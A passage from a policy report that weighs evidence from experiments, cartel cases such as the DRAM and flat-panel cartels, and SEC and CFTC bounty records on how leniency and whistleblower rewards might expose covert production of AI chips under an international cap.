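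Of the 192 students, 48 started with a version in which firms owed damages, then switched to one in which the first firm to confess owed none and its partners paid the full amount. Reporting rose from 43 to 69 percent. Under a chip cap, the plaintiffs would probably be chipmakers that obeyed the limit. If member states allowed damages suits, they would do well to shield the first confessor from them as well as from fines.

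### Employees, money and public opinion

In all of these experiments, one person makes every decision for a firm. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, studied employees instead. Their subjects were 324 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some formed firms of a manager and two employees, and others played members of the public. The members of each firm first solved quizzes for shared earnings, to build some loyalty.

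The manager could then break the law. This brought more money into the firm, a quarter of which went to each employee, but it cost every member of the public $1. Employees had to say in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions, an employee who reported received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50.

The researchers also varied, between sessions, whether members of the public could send a smiling or frowning face to anyone who reported, and whether those members knew that the manager's offence had cost them money. The table shows how many employees were willing to report.

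| | Public knew of the harm | Public did not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward, no faces | 25% | 21% |
| No reward, faces | 22% | 6% |
| Reward, no faces | 19% | 61% |
| Reward, faces | 55% | 31% |

Each figure comes from only 14 to 28 employees, and the 6 percent is one person out of 16, but the broad pattern is fairly clear. The reward increased reporting in three of the four comparisons, and the prospect of public judgment did not make it less effective. Judgment discouraged reporting when the public was unaware of the harm, but when the public knew, it encouraged reporting by employees who stood to receive a reward. Butler and colleagues conclude that programs should pay whistleblowers and, where the harm is hard to see, shield them from public attention.

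An engineer's neighbors would probably not feel harmed by extra AI chips, and some might owe their jobs to the chips. This situation resembles the one in the right-hand column, so an inspecting body should plan to keep its informants' names secret even after a case ends.

The faces affected only left-leaning students, while right-leaning students responded only to money. The researchers had not expected this, so they repeated part of the experiment with 153 students at a more conservative university in Dallas, and the results supported the pattern.

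In another laboratory experiment, reported in *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that fines for insiders who stay silent, rewards, and even a simple instruction to report increased reporting, with fines working best. A host state that supported the cap could make silence an offence, but a foreign inspecting body could hardly fine engineers whose government was protecting the fab. The experiment also found that insiders were more willing to report misconduct that had hurt them, whereas most of those engineers would gain from the extra production, if only through bonuses and secure jobs.

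Other experiments found that offering money can reduce reporting. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), surveyed more than 2,000 employees about misconduct at work, varying the legal incentives for reporting it, including rewards, protection from retaliation, a duty to report and penalties for silence. In some cases, offering a reward made people less willing to report. This risk arose mainly when they already considered the misconduct seriously wrong. Money mattered more when the misconduct bothered them less. The survey reached working adults, but it measured what they said they would do, without facing any consequences. An experiment by Berger and Perreault likewise found that reward programs can reduce reporting in certain contexts, which they attribute to money displacing a moral motive.

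One engineer might see a breach of a chip cap as a threat to the world, while another might see it as a paperwork offence. A bounty would therefore do more to persuade the second engineer to report the breach, and a small bounty might discourage the first from reporting it.

### Small stakes and short secrets

Subjects earned about €14 on average in Amsterdam, €13 in Düsseldorf, €25 in Stockholm and Rome, and $29 in Santa Barbara, for one to two hours. Bigoni and colleagues gave everyone 1,000 points at the start to make bankruptcy unlikely. The ranking of the rules may hold at larger stakes, but there is little reason to expect the percentages to. No experiment has offered a life-changing sum, so it remains unclear whether a $10 million bounty would crowd out moral motives.

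The rewards were also unrealistically certain. A report always led to a conviction, and the money arrived the same day. The engineer in the earlier example had a 21 percent chance of collecting a bounty. At those odds, the $5 reward in Santa Barbara would have been worth about $1, less than the $2.50 that reporting cost.

Loyalty among participants was also weak. Butler and colleagues measured it with a game in which people chose an effort level between 110 and 170 and did best by matching their partners. The lowest effort in a group averaged 124 within firms and 119 among members of the public. The difference is real, but a morning of shared quizzes creates far less loyalty than working in the same fab for ten years or believing that the chips will protect one's country.

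The subjects also had no say in whom they conspired with, whereas the managers of a covert fab could choose people they trusted. Long relationships also seem to matter. Butler and colleagues describe a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu in which amnesty and rewards strongly deterred one-off deals but did much less when the same people kept dealing with each other. But people who keep a secret for years have more time to quarrel, lose their jobs or change their minds than subjects in a two-hour session.

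Subjects in these experiments did not risk prison or exile. The worst that could happen to one who reported a cartel was a price war with a stranger. The experiments may therefore understate how well amnesty works on price-fixers in the United States, where avoiding prison is one of the main reasons for a manager to confess. They may also overstate how willing engineers would be to report a fab that the host state protects, because there the engineer who reports is the one at risk of prison.

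## What cartel records show about leniency, including the memory-chip cartel

Members of real cartels risk prison and fines of hundreds of millions of dollars, which laboratory experiments can't reproduce. But researchers can study only the cartels that authorities catch, so a change in the number of cases may reflect a change in detection or in the number of cartels.

Heavy use of a leniency program doesn't show that the program reduces collusion. Chang and Harrington (2009), in *The Impact of a Corporate Leniency Program on Antitrust Enforcement and Cartelization*, cite a count in which the European Commission granted full or partial leniency in 45 of the 50 cartel cases it decided between 1998 and 2007. The discounts cut the average fine per cartel from €199 million to €123 million. They point out that firms might apply that often even if the program were so generous that it encouraged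 collusion.

### Reading deterrence from the cases that authorities find

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) gets around this problem by tracking how the number of discoveries changes over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 200 active cartels. Each year the authority catches 10 percent of them, another 10 percent collapse on their own, and 40 new ones form, so the total stays at 200. A reform then doubles the share the authority catches. The table shows how many cartels the authority finds each year if the reform also discourages new ones and if it doesn't.

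| | Before the reform | First year after | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 new cartels a year, as before | 20 | 40 | 27 |
| 20 new cartels a year | 20 | 40 | 13 |

Discoveries jump in both cases, then decline as the stock of cartels shrinks. They fall below their original level only if fewer cartels are forming, so a jump followed by such a fall is a sign of both better detection and deterrence.

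Miller found this pattern after the 1993 reform that made American amnesty automatic. His data covered 342 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1985 and 2005. He estimated that the reform cut the rate of cartel formation by roughly 60 percent and raised the rate of detection by about as much.

These effects are large, but they come from one reform in one country. Frisch (2016), in *The Effectiveness of the Dutch Leniency Program*, notes that Miller controlled for economic growth and the department's budget but had no comparison group, so an outside event could explain part of the pattern. One possibility is that Congress had raised the maximum fine for companies tenfold in 1990. Frisch applied the same method to Dutch cartels and found signs of better detection but only partial evidence of deterrence.

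The first European results were less encouraging. *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (Brenner, 2009) examined 61 cartels that the European Commission punished between 1990 and 2003. After the Commission introduced leniency in 1996, its investigations were about a year and a half shorter, and it seemed to learn more about each cartel. But neither the number of cartels it found nor their duration suggested that leniency was breaking them up.

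The rules probably explain the difference. Until 2002 the Commission decided case by case how much of a fine to waive, and it refused full amnesty to ringleaders. The American program had the same weakness before 1993. Brenner's data ended a year after the Commission changed both rules. *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, which focuses on the program after the 2002 reform, does find the pattern expected of a successful program. An inspecting body that wanted confessions from chipmakers would therefore do well to promise amnesty in advance.

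That later European evidence is based on how long the discovered cartels had lasted. When an effective leniency program begins, the least stable cartels collapse at once. The authority then mostly finds more stable ones that have run for years, so the average duration of discovered cartels rises. If leniency also breaks up the stable cartels sooner, the average later falls.

Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*, tested this using purely Spanish cartels as a comparison group, because the Commission adopted leniency in 1996 but Spain's national authority did so only in 2008. The average duration of discovered cartels roughly doubled in the short run and fell by about 57 percent in the long run. Fines rose, even after the discounts. Investigations also seem to have become longer, contrary to Brenner's result, perhaps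 because confessing firms hand over so many documents.

This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, though a Spanish cartel of local suppliers may not represent a Europe-wide one well. Borrell and colleagues also concede they cannot tell whether leniency makes the toughest undetected cartels more stable, as it could in Harrington and Chang's simulations.

*The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* (Dong, Massa and Zaldokas, 2019) examined company profits, rather than counting cartels, as countries passed leniency laws between 1990 and 2012. Gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, fell among the affected firms. Since colluding firms charge more whether or not anyone catches them, this is some of the best evidence that leniency reduces collusion itself. An earlier version, *Busted! Now What?* (2014), also found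 that the laws led to more convictions.

Firms responded by merging more often, and some of these mergers hurt the firms' business customers. Merging with a rival removes a partner who might confess and makes joint pricing legal. A fab that planned to exceed its cap could similarly buy its packaging contractor. The extra chips would still be illegal, but one fewer independent firm could report them, so an inspecting body might want to know about such purchases.

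### How often the investigation comes first

*Delays in Leniency Application* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) examined the timing of applications in European cartel cases decided between 1996 and 2012 and found that many firms were slow to apply, though officials like to describe leniency as a race. In the main sample of 96 cartels, 78 had at least one applicant. More than three-quarters of the first applications came after the cartel had ended, and nearly 40 percent came at least a year after. More than half came after the European Commission's dawn raids, the surprise inspections that open an investigation.

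A firm that has left a cartel can have good reason to delay confessing. It stays eligible for amnesty as long as nobody else exposes the cartel, and an early confession would draw attention to one that might never be discovered. The average delay fell from 20 months under the 1996 program to nine months under the 2002 one, but in nine months a covert batch of chips could be sold, installed and used to train several models.

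Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, studied European cases from 1996 to 2014. The start of an investigation did not change the rate at which members of the investigated cartel applied for leniency, but it raised the rate in other markets where one of the same firms was also colluding. The 2002 reform increased the rate at which firms confessed before any investigation began.

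American prosecutors encourage this spread with "leniency plus." A company that pleads guilty to fixing the price of one product can get a smaller fine if it is the first to report a cartel in another product, and it receives full amnesty for the second cartel. If it doesn't report the second cartel and prosecutors find out, they ask for a heavier sentence. According to Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency* (2019), about half of the Antitrust Division's criminal cases grow out of an investigation of a separate market. The same rule could help expose covert chip production, because a packaging contractor caught handling one fab's undeclared batch might well know about another's.

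Sometimes an individual exposes a cartel before any member applies for leniency. *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* (Sauvagnat, 2010) describes a car glass cartel that an anonymous informant reported to the European Commission. The Commission raided several producers in 2005, and the Japanese company Asahi Glass and its European subsidiary applied for leniency only after the raids. The Commission halved their fine because their evidence strengthened the case. In 2008 it imposed fines of €1.38 billion, a record at the time.

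Sauvagnat's model explains why such a raid can lead to confessions even if it finds little. The firms can't see how strong the authority's evidence is, so some will confess in cases that it could never have proved. This depends on the firms believing that a raid might succeed, and a fab whose host state turns inspectors away would have little reason to believe that.

### The memory-chip cartel

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the main working memory of computers, and manufacturers stack it to make high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix (then Hynix) once belonged to the same DRAM cartel. The other main members were Germany's Infineon and Elpida, a joint venture of the Japanese firms NEC and Hitachi.

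According to the American charges, the cartel ran from 1999 to June 2002. Its victims were computer makers that bought memory in bulk, including Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway. These buyers renegotiated prices every few weeks. Before quoting a price, sales managers at the memory firms called or met their counterparts at the other firms to find out what they intended to charge and to agree on prices.

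Memory prices collapsed in 2001, then rose steeply that winter although computer sales were weak, and computer makers complained. In June 2002 the Justice Department sent subpoenas to the memory firms, including Micron. Micron probably applied for amnesty only after receiving its subpoena, but the department keeps the dates of such applications secret. One of Micron's regional sales managers withheld and altered notes that the subpoena covered, and he later pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. The company cooperated, however, and in late 2004 it told investors that it did not expect charges.

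The other four pleaded guilty, one after another, between 2004 and 2006.

| Company | Home country | US fine | EU fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Micron | United States | None | None |
| Samsung | South Korea | $300 million | €145.7 million |
| Hynix | South Korea | $185 million | €51.5 million |
| Infineon | Germany | $160 million | €56.7 million |
| Elpida | Japan | $84 million | €8.5 million, shared with NEC and Hitachi |

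The Justice Department also charged 18 people. Most pleaded guilty, and managers from Germany, South Korea and the United States accepted prison terms of 4 to 14 months. A Samsung vice president for marketing received the longest term. One Hynix manager in the United States insisted on a trial, but the jury could not reach a verdict and prosecutors dropped the case.

Micron had also confessed to the European Commission in 2002, but the Commission did not decide the case until May 2010. It fined nine companies, including Toshiba, Mitsubishi and Taiwan's Nanya, a total of €331 million, and waived Micron's fine. It reduced Infineon's fine by 45 percent for its cooperation, Hynix's by 27 percent and Samsung's by 18 percent. The case took eight years, which is slow even for a cartel, and a covert fab could have moved through several generations of AI chips in that time.

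In 2007, Micron agreed to pay about $90 million to settle a class action by direct buyers. It still did far better than the rivals it competed with for every large order.

The governments concerned had strong reasons to care about these companies. South Korean banks, some of them state-controlled, had repeatedly rescued Hynix, and in 2003 the United States put duties of about 44 percent on Hynix's chips to offset what it judged to be subsidies. Yet South Korea did not stop its citizens from travelling to the United States to serve prison sentences. Seoul had not ordered the price-fixing, and the companies needed to keep their American customers.

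### The flat-panel cartel

In 2006, the year after it pleaded guilty in the memory-chip case, Samsung reported a cartel in liquid-crystal display panels, the screens in laptops, monitors and televisions. The sequence fits Zhou's finding that an investigation in one market prompts confessions in others, though Samsung may have had other reasons for reporting.

From 2001, managers from four Taiwanese and two South Korean panel makers met about once a month in Taipei, at what they called "crystal meetings." They exchanged figures on production and shipments and agreed on prices. At first senior executives met in hotel rooms. Later they sent more junior staff, partly to attract less notice. The companies held about 60 of these meetings.

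The Justice Department gave Samsung amnesty. LG Display, the other South Korean member, pleaded guilty and paid $400 million, and Chi Mei of Taiwan paid $220 million. Japan's Sharp paid $120 million over separate deals with rivals on panels for particular customers. The European Commission fined five companies €649 million in December 2010 and again spared Samsung.

AU Optronics of Taiwan refused to plead guilty and went to trial in San Francisco, where managers from other panel makers testified about the meetings. In March 2012 the jury convicted the company and two of its top executives. Prosecutors asked for a $1 billion fine, and the judge imposed $500 million, which equalled the largest antitrust fine in American history. The executives were each sentenced to three years in prison, far more than anyone in the memory case. The company argued that American law did not apply to meetings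 in Taiwan, but an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2014.

The trial showed other firms what they risked by holding out. But courts have limited power over foreign managers, and some of the other executives indicted in the United States stayed in Asia. AU Optronics fared better in China, where it was the first to report and the authorities waived its fine when they punished the panel makers in 2013.

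Taiwan had made flat panels a national priority, much as South Korea had backed its memory makers. These two cases are therefore the best evidence that amnesty can work on Asian and American chip and display makers that are very important to their governments. But they involved ordinary commercial crime. No government had asked for the meetings in Taipei, and a manager who described them to American prosecutors was not revealing a state secret. Every company also wanted to keep its sales in the United States. A chipmaker with large exports to the countries that enforce a cap would be in a similar position. One that made covert chips for its own government would risk much more at home by confessing, and it would have much less foreign business to protect.

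### Why firms stopped applying

By the late 2010s, lawyers on both sides of the Atlantic had noticed that fewer firms were confessing to cartels. The OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023) puts the drop in its members' jurisdictions at 58 percent between 2015 and 2021 and reports a similar trend in most regions.

The usual explanation is private damages. Competition Policy International's *Cartels Recent Developments* (2022) links the fall in European applications to the surge in lawsuits after the Damages Directive, which made it easier for victims to sue. Samsung had amnesty in the flat-panel case but still agreed to pay about $240 million to settle claims by American consumers and states. Damages also made subjects in the Düsseldorf experiment less willing to confess.

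American law limits the damages owed by a cartel member that confesses and cooperates, but the lawyer John Taladay, writing in Competition Policy International's 2019 issue, argued that the limit does little before trial, and most cases settle before then. In the same issue, Borrell and his co-authors more optimistically attributed the long-run decline in cartel discoveries to deterrence. But discoveries could fall either because there are fewer cartels or because fewer members confess. The timing in Europe favors the explanation that damages discourage confessions, though both could be true.

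### The recovery in Europe

The European Commission now says leniency has recovered. In an interview reported in Freshfields' *European Commission Says Leniency Returns*, Maria Jaspers, the Commission's director for cartels, credits improvements such as an online application portal, fuller guidance and no-names consultations. Freshfields, a law firm that advises applicants, doubts that these changes did much on their own. A faster application process hardly affects a decision that could cost a company hundreds of millions of euros in damages.

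Jaspers also credits the Commission's own detection efforts, which seem a more plausible cause because waiting to apply becomes riskier for a firm as the Commission finds more cartels by itself. After the number of applications fell, the Commission invested in market screening, an anonymous tip line and the analysis of public statements such as companies' calls with investors. About half of its current cartel investigations began without a leniency application, and it intends to keep roughly that balance.

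Jaspers has said that the Commission is also receiving leniency applications from Asian companies again. None had applied for several years, according to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed*. This matters for a chip cap because most of the firms that could confess to covert production are Asian. The gap also shows that one company's past use of amnesty, like Samsung's in 2006, doesn't guarantee that others from the region will keep applying.

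The size of the recovery is hard to judge. The European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) says the Commission receives "a significant number" of applications from a wide range of sectors, but gives no figure. In France, applications have grown by an average of 45 percent a year since 2020, according to LexBlog's summary of a study the French competition authority published in January 2026. The starting point was probably low, since 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. French companies, which rarely applied five years ago, now account for 30 percent of applicants, and American companies for 20 percent.

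### What deters applicants

The French authority also asked more than 60 competition lawyers what makes firms confess or keep quiet. 93 percent said that the risk of damages lawsuits still deters applicants, although French law already gives firms with full immunity some protection from them. Companies also find it hard to admit wrongdoing that could ruin their reputation, and some fear retaliation. Several lawyers suggested that the authority should not publish decisions that would reveal who had confessed.

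Fear of prosecution was another deterrent. French law shields executives from criminal charges only if their company receives full immunity, so managers whose company comes forward second may be confessing to a crime. Engineers and managers in a covert supply chain would face the same problem if the inspecting body protected only the staff of the first firm to come forward.

About two-thirds of the lawyers favored shielding a fully immune firm from damages whenever victims could recover their losses from the other members. Britain's competition authority has proposed giving the first confessor complete immunity from such claims. The Commission opposes this. According to Jones Day, Jaspers argues that a larger reward for the first firm would discourage the others from confessing, and that the Commission often needs several of them to prove a case. That objection would also apply to some extent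 in a chip case, but an inspecting body that rarely found violations on its own might have no case without a first confessor.

The lawyers ranked the reduction in fines as the strongest reason firms apply for leniency, closely followed by investigations, dawn raids and the perceived risk of detection. An application to another country's authority was also a strong motive. Distrust among cartel members was only a moderate one, which is hard to reconcile with models in which firms confess mainly because they expect a partner to do so. The ranking may understate distrust, because lawyers hear the reasons clients give them, and a manager may prefer to talk about legal risk than about suspecting an old business partner. But if the ranking is right, an inspecting body would get more confessions by convincing chipmakers that inspectors might find the extra wafers than by trying to make the firms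 distrust one another.

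## What the records of bounty programs show

Employee reports can raise a chipmaker's risk of detection without more inspectors. Few cartel cases show whether paying for such reports works, because most competition authorities have only recently begun to pay for them or still don't. The best evidence comes from American anti-fraud programs.

The SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The ten largest awards on the list in the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown* total about $850 million, or 39 percent of that money, and one award in May 2023 was $279 million. The other recipients averaged around $3 million each, which is still more than most engineers would lose by giving up their careers.

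### Three years of SEC awards

The SEC's fiscal year ends on September 30. The table combines the SEC's annual reports with the comparison in WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The adjusted figures leave out money that the SEC counts as already paid in other proceedings. For 2025, they also leave out some other judgments.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
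| Whistleblower awards | Over $255 million | Over $60 million | Over $158 million |
| People receiving them | 47 | 48 | 65 |
| Average per person | $5.4 million | $1.3 million | $2.4 million |
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Payments ordered from violators | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion ($2.7 billion adjusted) | $1.1 billion ($0.9 billion adjusted) |

Sadoudi (2026) points out in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* that the fall looks even steeper from fiscal 2023, when awards came to about $600 million. But nearly half of that was the $279 million award. In fiscal 2024, two people shared $98 million from one case. In April 2026, one person received more than $50 million for early information about a company that had misled investors (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip*, 2026). That was about a third of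 the year's total, and the other 64 recipients averaged $1.7 million.

Awards also come years after the tips, and payments come later still. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that $170 million left the award fund that year, although new awards totaled only $60 million. About $110 million of the money was for earlier awards, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). SEC staff recommended 82 awards in fiscal 2025, and many of these probably became final in fiscal 2026. Timing therefore explains some of the dip and recovery.

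The SEC's decisions also came unevenly within fiscal 2026. In the first quarter, it denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. In *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, Wang (2026) counts $88 million awarded to 25 people by August 10. If that count is complete, the other 40 recipients got their decisions in the last seven weeks of the fiscal year.

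Most people who claim an award don't get one. In fiscal 2025, the SEC issued final denials to 275 people, nearly six for each person it rewarded. Often the investigators had never received the claimant's information or hadn't used it. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a lawyer for whistleblowers, argues in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) that the office was clearing a backlog of weak claims and that the 82 recommended awards were a good sign.

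Even successful claimants can lose part of their award. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the claimant had waited too long to report, up from three the year before, and four because the claimant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Penalties for delay give insiders a reason not to wait for a violation to grow, but eight cases are too few to show whether they change anyone's behavior.

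One whistleblower that year explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved investigators a great deal of time, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money from the violators. An engineer who exposed a fab protected by its host state could easily receive nothing for the same reason.

### Who sends tips, and from where

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The same two had sent over 14,000 the year before and nearly 7,000 the year before that. Everyone else sent about 11,000 tips in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024, then about 15,000 in fiscal 2025, an increase of more than a third. The lack of growth between 2023 and 2024 had led Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* to suggest that the program was leveling off. Arnold & Porter's *Top Takeaways From the Annual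 Report on the SEC’s Whistleblower Program* (2024) also judged that tips had probably peaked.

In fiscal 2024, 62 percent of the people who received awards were insiders. The rest were outsiders such as investors, competitors and market analysts. Ten of the 47 awards relied at least partly on the whistleblower's own analysis, which can draw on public material. This is encouraging for a chip program, because a rival firm or a customs analyst might spot signs of covert production without risking arrest in the host state.

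Tips also come from abroad. The largest foreign sources in fiscal 2024 were Canada, Britain, India, Australia and Germany. In fiscal 2025, China entered the top five, behind Canada, Britain, Italy and Germany. Some people in China are evidently willing to report to an American regulator. But the ranking doesn't show how many of them were insiders or whether any reported a company that mattered to the Chinese government. Someone who reports losing money on a fraudulent stock offering takes a much smaller risk than an engineer who reveals what a strategic fab is making.

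The SEC's rules allow a larger percentage award for violations that happened partly abroad, because investigators find it harder to detect them or gather evidence without an informant. The same reasoning would apply to nearly every tip about a foreign fab.

### What an uncertain award does to trust

An insider has to decide whether to speak long before officials decide how much to pay, so a bounty's effect depends on the insider's confidence in officials who may not yet hold their jobs. The engineer in the earlier example faced costs of $1.5 million and had a 21 percent chance of collecting $10 million. If news of denials led the engineer to halve the estimated chance, the expected payment would fall to about $1 million, and the engineer would stay silent. The inspecting body would then have to offer more than $14 million to restore the incentive.

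The rise in tips in fiscal 2025 doesn't disprove this. People who reported that year had seen the $255 million total for 2024 but not the $60 million total for 2025, which the SEC published in February 2026. Potential informants also learn about awards mostly from lawyers and the press. Constantine Cannon's *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026), from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, criticizes the agency for making almost no effort to publicize the 2025 results.

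The first reports on fiscal 2026 are mixed. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026) still considers the agency stingier than it used to be but sees strong support for the program. The Outten & Golden lawyers, who also represent whistleblowers, counted 18 final award orders between January and early July 2026, more than two and a half times as many as in all of 2025.

Future awards may be small whatever the agency's attitude, because they are a share of penalties, which have shrunk. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports that the number of actions against public companies fell by 71 percent in fiscal 2026. If whistleblowers contributed to 42 percent of the roughly $860 million in adjusted payments ordered that year, and the SEC collects all of the money and awards them 20 percent of their part, they would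 eventually share about $70 million. That is less than half of what the SEC awarded in fiscal 2026.

The 42 percent figure comes from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets. Law360's *A Look At SEC, CFTC's Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024) quotes the CFTC as saying that whistleblowers are involved in about that share of its enforcement matters. In fiscal 2026, the CFTC awarded whistleblowers over $193 million, according to Phillips & Cohen (2026), which was more than the SEC awarded that year. The SEC's weak years therefore seem to reflect its own caseload and decisions more than a general decline of bounties.

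A bounty program also needs a reserve. The SEC's award fund held $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025, about twice the next year's awards. The CFTC's program had a funding crisis, partly because it had grown so quickly. An inspecting body that collected few fines would have no reserve unless member governments paid into one at the start. That money would also let it promise whistleblowers a minimum payment even if the host state stopped a fab from paying its fine.

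Informants also need to believe that the agency will defend them. In fiscal 2024, the SEC brought 11 cases against firms and individuals for discouraging people from reporting, the most in any year. One investment adviser had made 12 job candidates sign agreements that barred them from disclosing confidential information, even voluntarily to a government agency. Chipmakers rely heavily on confidentiality agreements to protect their production methods, so a chip program would need a clear exception for reports to inspectors. But in the first 13 years of its whistleblower program, the SEC brought only five cases over actual retaliation.

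### Whether money brings insiders forward

Award totals can't show how many people would have reported without a reward. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied that question in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by comparing industries. They traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, before the SEC's program existed. Employees exposed about 17 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed more than the SEC.

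Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in industries where they had no prospect of a reward. The difference comes from the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of what the government recovers. The share is usually 15 to 25 percent if the Justice Department joins the case. Health care companies bill the government constantly, so their employees can often use the law.

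Some of the gap between health care and other industries may come from better evidence rather than from money. Every false bill leaves a record, and many clerks and nurses can see that a patient never had the treatment. A fab also keeps detailed records, but few of its workers can tell from them that a chip is illegal, as the example of the undeclared batch showed.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos avoided much of this problem in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) by comparing lawsuits under a single law, the False Claims Act. American appeals courts have interpreted the act differently, so a whistleblower's prospects of payment have depended partly on which court's rulings applied. People filed more lawsuits where the incentives were stronger. The Justice Department also investigated those cases for longer and joined a larger share of them, and more of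 them ended in settlements.

The last two results matter most for a chip program. If larger rewards had mainly attracted opportunists, the government should have found a smaller share of cases worth joining. But American courts and prosecutors could obtain the companies' records and test each accusation. The theory of false reports suggests that larger rewards would work less well for an inspecting body that couldn't enter the fab.

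### Whether bounties prevent violations

More reports are useful, but a cap is meant to prevent extra chips. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested for prevention in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). The SEC's bounty covered all listed companies at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. However, some companies had already faced a similar threat. Several states have false claims laws that an employee could use against a company whose shares the state's pension fund owned. The SEC's bounty changed less for these companies.

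Berger and Lee compared how the two groups changed after Congress created the program. They estimated that the program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12 to 22 percent relative to the others. This estimate probably understates the total effect, because the comparison companies may have become more careful too. But researchers cannot observe fraud directly, and companies that attract state pension funds may differ from the rest in ways that are hard to adjust for.

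If the estimate is about right, the bounty deterred a significant minority of frauds. A similar effect would be useful under a chip cap, but too small for governments to rely on bounties alone. The estimate also comes from companies that had to pay any fine a court imposed.

In one case outside the United States, the host state protected secrecy. Heinrich Kieber, a former employee of the LGT banking group in Liechtenstein, copied records of clients with hidden accounts and sold them to Germany's foreign intelligence service for more than €4 million. The affair became public in February 2008, when German police searched the home of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post. Liechtenstein sought Kieber's arrest.

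In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2021), Niels Johannesen and Tim Stolper used the news that a bank employee had sold a client list as a natural experiment. They examined the share prices of banks linked to offshore tax evasion and compared foreigners' deposits in tax havens with deposits elsewhere. The share prices and the tax-haven deposits both fell after the leak. Clients of other banks had no other new reason to distrust their own bankers, so one well-publicized report can deter people far beyond the firm it concerns.

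In several respects this is the closest precedent for paying an engineer in a hostile host state. A foreign government bought the information, the informant had broken local law, and the local authorities wanted to punish him. But Germany could prosecute the tax evaders because they lived in Germany, whereas an inspecting body that bought a fab's production logs would have to act against a company or government beyond its reach. The fall in deposits also doesn't mean all the clients became honest, since some could move their money into assets that the banking statistics miss.

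### Thirty people who spoke

Statistics about awards reveal little about the recipients, because the SEC keeps their names secret. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, instead studied whistleblowers whose stories are public. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Each took between 90 minutes and three hours to research, mainly from interviews and press reports.

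The table gives a range where the sources left some cases unclear. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the share is between 57 and 67 percent.

| | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Had a moral motive | 87–100% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Held a grudge | 33–63% |
| Reported anonymously | 13% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
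| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |

The typical whistleblower was a well-educated employee in their forties at a large organization, usually in a middle or senior position. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, but ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years.

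Eight of the 30 had some financial motive, such as a reward or the prospect of gaining at work. This low share is weak evidence about whether bounties work, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

The sample also leaves out nearly everyone whose experience would help in judging a bounty. The SEC hides the identity of the people it pays, so they rarely become famous. Someone who quietly reported a fraud, collected $3 million and kept their job would almost certainly not appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the same problem affects the 13 percent figure for anonymity. Of the four people who stayed anonymous at first, two were later identified against their wishes: Chelsea Manning, who leaked American military files, and Reality Winner, who leaked an intelligence report.

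A second limitation is that all 30 got their information out. To learn what makes people speak, researchers would also need to study those who knew and kept quiet. If 87 percent of the silent colleagues were equally troubled by what they saw, conscience would not explain who spoke. Beri and Baker looked for information about such colleagues but found too little to publish. Retaliation could also be over- or underrepresented in these cases, because dramatic punishment makes a story famous, but early enough punishment may keep a story from coming out.

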